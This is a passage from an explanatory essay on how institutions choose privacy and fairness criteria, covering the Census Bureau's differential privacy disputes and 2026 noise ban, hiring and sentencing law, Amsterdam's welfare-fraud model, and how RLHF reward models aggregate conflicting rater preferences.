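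Everybody uses the same published tables, so nobody can buy a more private or more accurate census. The agency has to estimate what the public as a whole wants, and Abowd and Schmutte acknowledged that researchers knew too little about how much people value privacy or accuracy. Their method also adds up benefits and harms across the population. Residents of a small town that loses funding because of a noisy count may not think that slightly more privacy for millions of people elsewhere makes up for the loss.

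### Disputes over the 2020 data

In 2021 a group of mostly Harvard political scientists and statisticians, including Christopher Kenny and Kosuke Imai, simulated many voting districts using the Bureau's test data. They found that the algorithm undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts, and that districts drawn from the noisy data would probably violate the rule that districts must have nearly equal populations. *Census TopDown*, which used reconstructed data from Texas, had raised less concern about population balance.

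Other researchers replied that Kenny's group had compared the test data with the published 2010 figures, which contained errors from swapping, so a difference between the two did not show which was wrong. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues answered in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022) that swapping had left the total population of each block unchanged. This is a good defence of their finding about unequal districts, but a weaker defence of the findings about race, because swapping did change the racial make-up of blocks.

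Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from giving states altered figures, and expert witnesses cited outside analyses of the test data. A paid expert for the challengers told reporters that the inventors of differential privacy would regard such a high epsilon as pointless. Critics therefore objected both that the Bureau had added too much noise and that it had added too little to protect anyone. The court ruled for the government on procedural grounds without deciding the technical questions, and the case ended that September.

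Small communities were most at risk from the added noise. At a workshop in December 2019, data users reported problems with figures for small areas and certain population groups, and the National Congress of American Indians and the Alaska Federation of Natives asked the Bureau to discuss the method in its formal consultations with tribes. Tribal areas often cross county and state lines. The Navajo Nation, for example, covers parts of New Mexico, Arizona and Utah, so its total would have been the sum of many pieces, each with its own noise. The Bureau changed the algorithm to treat the tribal areas within a state as if they formed a separate state, which made their figures more accurate without raising epsilon. The tribal totals still contained noise, while the states' own totals were exact.

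### Why explanations did not help

boyd and Sarathy (2022), in *Differential Perspectives*, drew on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews to explain why the argument grew worse the more the Bureau communicated. Its scientists had altered the data since 1990 and thought of the published figures as estimates. Many users thought of them as the actual count. When the Bureau asked in 2018 which statistics people most needed, they replied that they needed all of them. When it pointed out the errors in the 2010 data, to show that the new method was no worse, users felt that it had misled them for years.

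Most users could compare the new figures only with the old published ones, because the original records were confidential. Specialists in differential privacy asked to see the noisy counts from before the algorithm removed the negative numbers, since only these would show how much error the later steps added. Some lawyers feared that a second set of figures would cause trouble in redistricting cases. The specialists did not get the noisy counts in time to evaluate the system, so they could not fully endorse it.

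On this account, the two sides had different ideas of what census data are, and technical repairs or better explanations would not be enough to restore trust. Kenny and colleagues objected that people who understand the data can still disagree about how much accuracy to trade for privacy. Both explanations fit part of the dispute. Better information might have changed the minds of users who wrongly believed that the 2010 data were unaltered, but Kenny's group knew about swapping and still thought the Bureau had chosen badly.

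### Agreement on the definition, and its critics

Privacy specialists largely accepted one definition, whereas fairness specialists had proposed many reasonable ones that conflict. Nobody seriously disputed the mathematics of privacy, but the specialists argued about the size of epsilon, how to divide it and which statistics to keep exact. Their position was closer to that of the radiation regulators who shared the linear model but set different limits for workers. An acceptable level of risk from advanced AI is also a parameter like epsilon.

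An agreed definition of privacy made the choice between accuracy and privacy easier to see. Swapping also traded accuracy for privacy, and the Bureau must have chosen how many households to swap. Few people argued about the swapping rate because most didn't know it existed. boyd and Sarathy infer that it was between 2% and 4% nationally in 2010.

Some experts did reject the definition. Steven Ruggles, who directs the IPUMS population database at the University of Minnesota, argued with colleagues in 2019 that differential privacy went far beyond what the law required. As they read it, the law forbids the Bureau from revealing who gave an answer, but differential privacy also limits what it can reveal about the characteristics of people whose identities stay hidden. In 2021 Ruggles and David Van Riper criticised the Bureau's experiment for lacking anything like a control group, and estimated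 that most of its matches would have occurred by chance.

Part of this criticism is factual, and Bureau researchers led by Abowd responded to it in 2023. They looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most others on their block, so that a simple guess would usually be wrong. For 3.4 million of these people, they could infer it correctly about 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that the old tables exposed some people, though far fewer than the tens of millions the Bureau originally claimed, but it doesn't settle what the law should count as a breach.

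Kenny's group made the opposite criticism of the definition. An analyst can often predict a person's race from her surname and address, and the noise in the data hardly made these predictions less accurate. This does not violate differential privacy, because the prediction would work nearly as well without her record. But someone who wanted the census to keep her race private may not care how the analyst worked it out.

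### The 2026 ban

In October 2025 Senator Jim Banks wrongly claimed that the Bureau's "privacy" formula had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. Seats depend on state totals, which the Bureau kept exact. Ruggles said in Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* that getting rid of differential privacy would "have no impact on anything political".

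On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that forbids adding random noise to any of the Bureau's statistical products. The Bureau must instead prefer *coarsening* (rounding figures or grouping them into ranges) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately, without public comment, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families noted in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau confirmed that the ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 methods.

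The department gave accuracy as its main aim. Whether coarse figures are more accurate than noisy ones depends on what counts as an error. With an epsilon of 1, the Bureau would probably have reported a figure between 17 and 23 for the 20-person block. Under the new policy it might report nothing, or "0 to 49", which is certainly true but less useful to a school planner. Privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines points out in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the trade-off remains when noise is banned.

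Coarsening also requires officials to choose parameters, including how wide the ranges should be and how few people a place can have before they withhold its figures. They will no longer have one number that measures the total loss of privacy. Someone who already knows one withheld figure may also be able to calculate others by subtraction. The Data Foundation, a policy organisation, described the order as both a directive about methods and a policy choice about acceptable risk. In their joint *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the Population Association of America and other organisations of data users predicted less privacy, less usable data, or both.

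The committee that chose epsilon has also changed. Talking Points Memo reported in *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee* that a July 2026 revision made a political appointee its co-chair and removed a requirement that the Bureau reject political influence. Political appointees had not traditionally held permanent seats on the committee. Weighing privacy against accuracy is a political matter in the broad sense, so there is a case for giving elected officials a say, but neither the order nor the revised charter gave the public a say.

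The courts may still have to rule on the 2020 method. America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, is suing in Florida to keep the method out of the 2030 census and to have the 2020 figures revised. *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (Los Angeles Times, January 2026) reported that the Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss the case. The order has since given the group much of what it wanted for 2030, but does not apply to figures already published.

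The Census Bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to make the American Community Survey, its detailed yearly survey, comply fully with the order by 2029. Talking Points Memo reported in *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* that the survey's first 2025 results came out six weeks late and that the Bureau had set no date for the next batch, normally due in December.

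In September 2026 the administration also proposed leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 count and dropping the questions on race and ethnicity, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Public comments closed on 13 October. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) reported that the Office of Management and Budget was also reviewing a citizenship question. These proposals would change how much privacy people need. Dropping the race questions would leave less sensitive data to protect, but for many households an answer about citizenship could be more dangerous to reveal than anything they wrote on the 2020 form.

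## Up to 2026: how laws, regulators and affected people choose fairness criteria

Census Bureau officials chose epsilon, and the department that oversees them later banned their method. Nobody has had that much authority over fairness criteria. Courts, legislatures, city officials and employers have each made part of the choice, and the people assessed with these tools have occasionally had a say. Most of the resulting laws require somebody to measure or consider bias without specifying which kind, or how much, is acceptable.

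### The four-fifths rule

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, the company began requiring anyone it hired into the other departments to pass two general aptitude tests. In another case, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a set of tests that included these two.

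In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless they are related to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. The court did not say how large a difference between groups had to be.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group. If a company hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, which is below the threshold. The company would have had to hire 40 women to reach 0.80.

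This rule sets a criterion, a loose version of equal selection rates, but an employer that fails it can still defend its method by arguing that it predicts who will do the job well. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

The rule does not measure error rates. If 50 of the men and 35 of the women could do the job, and the company hired exactly those people, it would fail despite making no mistakes. If 50 men and 50 women could do the job, and the company hired the 50 capable men and 40 women who were not capable, it would pass despite rejecting every capable woman. It would fail Cole's criterion, but an employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Regulators can therefore almost never calculate false negative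 rates, although they can calculate selection rates for any employer that keeps records.

Employers can't simply adjust their results to satisfy the rule, either. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a 2003 promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The firefighters who had expected promotion sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. It held that an employer may not discard results for this reason without strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact suit. American employment law thus discourages unequal selection rates but also requires employers to treat individuals alike regardless of race, and judges decide which prevails when the two conflict.

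### The Loomis ruling

Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS in sentencing seven weeks after ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The charges were connected to a shooting that he denied taking part in. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, that the score described a group rather than him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

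In *State v. Loomis*, the court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use a risk score to determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long. Any report that contains a score must carry written warnings, including one that some studies had raised the question of whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

The ruling sets a procedure but does not choose a fairness criterion. Judges receive a warning that researchers dispute the tool's fairness, but it gives them no way to tell how much to discount a particular score. The court came closer to choosing a criterion when it considered sex. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that ignored sex would overestimate women's risk. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the scores more accurate, which is essentially the argument for calibration within groups. Loomis had not claimed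 that using sex violated his right to equal protection, so the court did not decide whether accuracy was a good enough reason.

Opposition to such tools soon went beyond the choice of criterion. *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (Hamilton, 2019) mentions a joint statement in which more than 100 civil rights, legal and watchdog organisations expressed concern about risk scores in pretrial release decisions.

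### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its *impact ratio*, which is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The female applicants in the example above have an impact ratio of 0.70.

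The law specifies what employers must measure but sets no score they must reach. Officials at the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explain in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers need not act on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Lawmakers expected publicity to put pressure on employers, since applicants could avoid those with poor results.

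Applicants would first have to find the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which 155 students at Cornell University searched for them as a job-seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, and outsiders can't tell which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

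Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios in the students' sample were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could become evidence in a federal discrimination case. Although the city set no threshold, the federal one may have influenced which audits were made public.

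Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

They also identified ways in which an audit can miss a disparity:

- *Missing data.* Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 30% and the ratio 0.6.
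- *The wrong cut point.* When a tool produces scores, auditors report the share of each group that scored above the median. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while men take all ten of the highest scores. An employer that interviews only ten people would then see no women, and the audit would report a perfect ratio.

City officials did little to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller examined their enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city promised improvements (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In 2026 it also passed *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council), which orders a study of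 how such tools affect employees.

### The EU, Colorado and the 2025 federal order

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems as "high-risk" if they help select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, decide who gets public benefits or estimate how likely people are to reoffend. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures against them, keep records and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

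The act sets out a process but does not say which statistic reveals a bias or how large a disparity is too large. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in these details, and a developer that follows approved standards will be presumed to comply with the act. If those standards name a fairness criterion, engineers and company representatives on technical committees will have chosen it. The act does decide whether some systems may be used at all. For example, it bans certain manipulative systems and systems that predict, solely from a personality profile, that someone will commit a crime.

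The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Colorado went further in 2024, passing an AI act that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to assess the systems every year. The act did not define discrimination by any statistic, but a company that ignored a large disparity could have broken the law. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a law that removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

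Colorado's replacement for its AI Act focuses on disclosure. Companies must document their systems and tell consumers when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

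In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which opposes the idea behind the four-fifths rule and aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, the doctrine pressures employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The order directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It sets no numerical criterion, but it treats fairness as equal treatment of individuals and denies that unequal selection rates are enough to suggest a violation.

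An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Women who applied to the company that hired 50% of men and 35% of women could therefore still sue, but they can expect less help from the federal government.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam chose a criterion openly and then tested a system against it. It had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

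Amsterdam had begun work in 2019 on Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is an account of the project based on interviews and city documents. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the journalists' analysis of the model.

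The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness measures for the original version. In the table, "wrongly flagged" means the model flagged an application that did not need investigating.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
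|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | All flagged ÷ whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model's false discovery rate showed bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch application was more often a mistake, while the other measures showed bias against non-Dutch applicants. Equalizing false discovery rates is the same as predictive parity, so Northpointe and ProPublica would have disagreed about this model too.

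The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

This choice is less protective than it sounds. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, so the model could wrongly flag a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants. This makes the gap look smaller when it is measured against the whole group. Non-Dutch applicants had a false positive share about 30% higher than Dutch applicants, but a false positive rate 70% higher. If the city had brought both shares to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

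### The Participation Council and the pilot

Several official bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but Amsterdam's Participation Council did not. The council is a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others that advises the city. Officials first presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate".

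Officials wanted to distribute wrongful investigations fairly, but the council doubted that the city should be screening applicants this way at all and was not asking for a different criterion. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had wanted to know whether the screening would be "to my advantage or disadvantage".

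The city continued. In tests on past applications, the original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating and more to other non-Western applicants, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in false positive share almost disappeared.

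Other gaps grew, including the one between the false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as one would expect from Chouldechova's formula when base rates differ. Parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that difference also increased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Multicalibration addresses a similar problem for calibration, but only in groups large enough to measure.

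The city nevertheless reported in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It then used the model on almost 1,600 real applications from June to August 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed attention. Its biases had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

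Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the model probably flagged too many people. A higher threshold could have corrected that, but it is not clear that it would have corrected the reversal by nationality. Some of the gap between men and women could also be due to chance in a pilot of this size.

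The city ended the pilot in November 2023 after spending roughly €500,000, and went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet's council had always said that the old process discriminated too. Its members wanted the city to deal with low benefits, constant paperwork and distrust of applicants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

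### Which criterion do people prefer?

In an experiment reported in 2019, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause tested which fairness criterion best matched the judgments of members of the public. Participants saw two algorithms' predictions for the same ten people, along with the true outcomes, and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program chose each new pair of algorithms to narrow down which criterion best explained a participant's answers. Equal selection rates fitted best for predictions of both crime and skin cancer, and still did when the researchers explained the alternatives and made them easier to compare.

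This result is awkward for computer scientists such as Hardt and colleagues, who had rejected equal selection rates. In the cancer example, that criterion could require doctors to miss cancers in one group or raise false alarms in another.

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the better repayer, split the money equally or divide it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, a proportional split gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200. In the first experiment, with 200 people, participants tended to consider the proportional split the fairest. The second, with 1,800 people, also gave the applicants' race. Participants showed more support for giving the whole sum to the better repayer if that person was Black, and the researchers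 took this as a sign of some support for affirmative action. Many real decisions don't allow a compromise like splitting the money, since a court either detains a defendant or doesn't.

In 2020 Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 people to weigh conflicting fairness criteria. Each participant compared two models for deciding bail. One model equalized a property such as accuracy across races but let another property differ, and the other model did the opposite. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, which is closer to ProPublica's position than to Northpointe's. But no preference was overwhelming, and on every trade-off a substantial minority felt strongly the other way.

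Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) interviewed twelve parents and social workers while they explored the data and predictions of a tool that estimates the risk of child maltreatment. Most leaned towards equalized odds, but twelve people can't represent everyone such a tool affects.

The public has not agreed on a fairness criterion. Preferences vary with the decision and with how researchers ask about it, and people disagree even when they answer the same question. Discussion may help people agree. In 2024 Luo, Nakao and colleagues asked 18 people without training in AI to choose criteria for credit ratings, first alone and then in teams, and the members of each team reached agreement. But agreement within a small team doesn't show that another team would choose the same criterion. AI developers who ask the public how chatbots should behave have the same difficulty.

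People may also have no general preference for researchers to find. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials can't rank values in the abstract. They discover how much they care about speed or accuracy only by choosing between particular policies. If that is also true of the public, asking people about false positive rates may create an opinion they didn't already have.

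Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is more impressed by a survey about harms, in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short stays in jail very harmful. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention is justified only if a defendant poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. Their method helps a court decide where to set its threshold, which Long considers the important question, without requiring anyone to understand a fairness criterion.

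### Did the fairness movement make a difference?

Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes writing it as an exercise in disillusionment. He judges that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He thinks it appealed to so many people partly because it seemed to take disputes about redistribution out of politics. Computer scientists got a well-defined problem, lawyers could apply existing laws, and companies could pass an audit without changing much. But deciding how strongly to correct a disparity still requires a value judgement.

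Narayanan's example is Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it considered cost and efficiency, but a news investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an area that qualified. Narayanan asks how much of a difference is acceptable and how far one company should be responsible for remedying centuries of injustice. Someone could devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer, so he thinks these questions should be settled through democratic politics.

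He also argues that the focus on discrimination distracts from other faults. Vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether their tools predict job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when a bookshelf appeared in the background. A tool that chose applicants at random would do very well in one of New York's audits, because it would select about the same share of each group.

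Some evidence counts against Narayanan's verdict, including examples he gives himself. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and the threat of lawsuits for these changes, and calls this pressure a notable achievement of the movement. The maker of the hospital tool also began to replace its label after Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem. In Amsterdam, a test against a fairness definition gave a city official grounds to stop a system before it affected many more people. Companies may also have held back other harmful tools because they expected an audit, but nobody can count these cases.

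The charge that the movement hid a political question in technical form applies to many of the technical papers, but not to Cole, Thorndike or Chouldechova, who openly treated fairness as more than a statistical question.

Leaving the choice to democratic politics is also difficult, because lawmakers have often avoided it. New York City requires employers to publish ratios without specifying which are acceptable, the EU has left the details to standards bodies, and Colorado withdrew its duty to prevent discrimination before anyone had to interpret it. Amsterdam's elected council never had the chance to choose. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, wanted the council to debate what counts as bias and when profiling is justified, but it learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, about four years after the city started designing it.

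## 2017 to 2026: human feedback as a stand-in for what people want

Researchers who asked the public to choose a fairness criterion found that people disagree. Companies that build chatbots collect people's judgements on a far larger scale and use them to train their systems, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers like it because people can often recognise a good answer even when they can't write down rules for producing one.

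Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method widely known in 2017. In one experiment, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people watch pairs of short clips and pick the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned after about 900 comparisons. Everyone agreed on what a backflip is, so each comparison gave information about the same goal. Chatbot developers use the same procedure for questions on which people want different things.

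### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

A developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text, then trains it further in six steps, each of which involves a value choice.

1. *The developer collects questions and has the model write several answers to each.* Raters can judge only what they see, so this selection affects which preferences the system learns.
2. *The developer hires raters.* As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, report, developers have used crowdwork and outsourcing services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, notes that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and that the company selected raters who agreed with its researchers.
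3. *The developer writes instructions explaining what makes an answer better.* When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.
4. *Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.* The record shows which answer won, but not whether the rater found the other slightly worse or appalling.
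5. *The developer fits a reward model*, which learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score.
6. *The developer adjusts the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.*

Choosing raters for efficiency can tilt a model toward people who have more time to give feedback. Stanford's course materials *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe an imagined assistant that learns from past reviews to help scientists review conference papers. A professor with few classes to teach writes 800-word reviews, while a postdoctoral researcher working 60 hours a week writes 400 words at midnight. A developer who mistakes length for thoroughness will collect more data from the professor. The assistant will then suit professors better, so they will use it more and supply still more data. The materials conclude that "every technical choice" in the process is a value choice.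 That is too strong, because a faster way of fitting the same reward model changes nobody's influence, but it is true of the six steps above.

The usual way to fit a reward model is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(X) is the score of answer X, the model assumes that

Pr(a rater prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 1.1 in X's favour means a 75% chance. The developer looks for the scores that minimise the total, over all comparisons, of

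ln(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))).

Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer X to Y. The average loss per comparison is 0.69 if the reward model scores both answers equally and 0.56 if it scores X higher by 1.1. If it scores X higher by 3, the loss rises to 0.80, because the loss heavily penalizes confident predictions of X for the 25 raters who chose Y. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.1, where the model predicts that 75% of raters prefer X.

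In the last step, the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β is a number that the developer chooses. If the original model gave X and Y equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model gives X 75% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 5 it gives X 99.6% of the time. A quarter of the raters preferred Y, and users almost never see it.

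### Three groups and three answers

Suppose users ask a chatbot whether their city should build a new airport. It can take a side (answer A), set out both sides (B) or decline to answer (C). A third of the raters want candour and rank the answers A, B, C. Another third want neutrality and rank them B, C, A. The rest think chatbots should stay out of politics but prefer an open opinion to a pretence of balance, so their ranking is C, A, B.

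| Comparison | Candour group | Neutrality group | Stay-out group | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 67% to 33% |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 67% to 33% |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 67% to 33% |

Each answer beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. If the developer starts from equal scores and raises A's slightly, the training loss on comparisons with B falls by as much as the loss on comparisons with C rises. The changes also cancel if the developer raises B's or C's score instead, so the loss is smallest when all three scores are equal. The reward model then predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer in any pair, although no rater is indifferent between any two of them.

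Equal scores also mean that training doesn't change how often the chatbot gives each answer. If the original model declined to answer 80% of the time, the trained one will too, even though the raters' preferences didn't favor declining overall.

Real groups would seldom be exactly equal, but small decisions can settle a near-tie. If the developer hires 40% of its raters from the candour group and 30% from each of the others, A gets the highest score. With equal groups, A also comes first if the developer adds a reworded copy of B, because A then beats two of its three rivals. Halpern and colleagues consider near-copies common, since a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. They describe a method that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, which keeps the scores stable when copies appear. A developer who uses it has to decide how alike two answers must be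 to count as close.

Another approach, *Nash learning from human feedback*, does not use a reward model. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority comparison. Here that mixture gives each answer a third of the time, which preserves the disagreement. The drawback is that neighbours who ask the same question about the airport may get an opinion, a summary and a refusal.

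### What comparisons leave out

The tie follows from a general result. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by a voting rule called *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer picked at random, which is 50% for all three answers about the airport. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Statisticians had proved versions of the result decades earlier, but without considering raters who want different things.

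Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. A developer might reasonably want a chatbot to behave that way, but few are likely to have chosen the Bradley–Terry method for this reason.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college and learns from its mostly well-off users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose reading about the grant is worth −1 point to the 80% of users who find it a small nuisance and 20 points to the rest. The average is 3.2 points. But an answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of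 comparisons with one that doesn't, so the reward model scores it 1.4 lower, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

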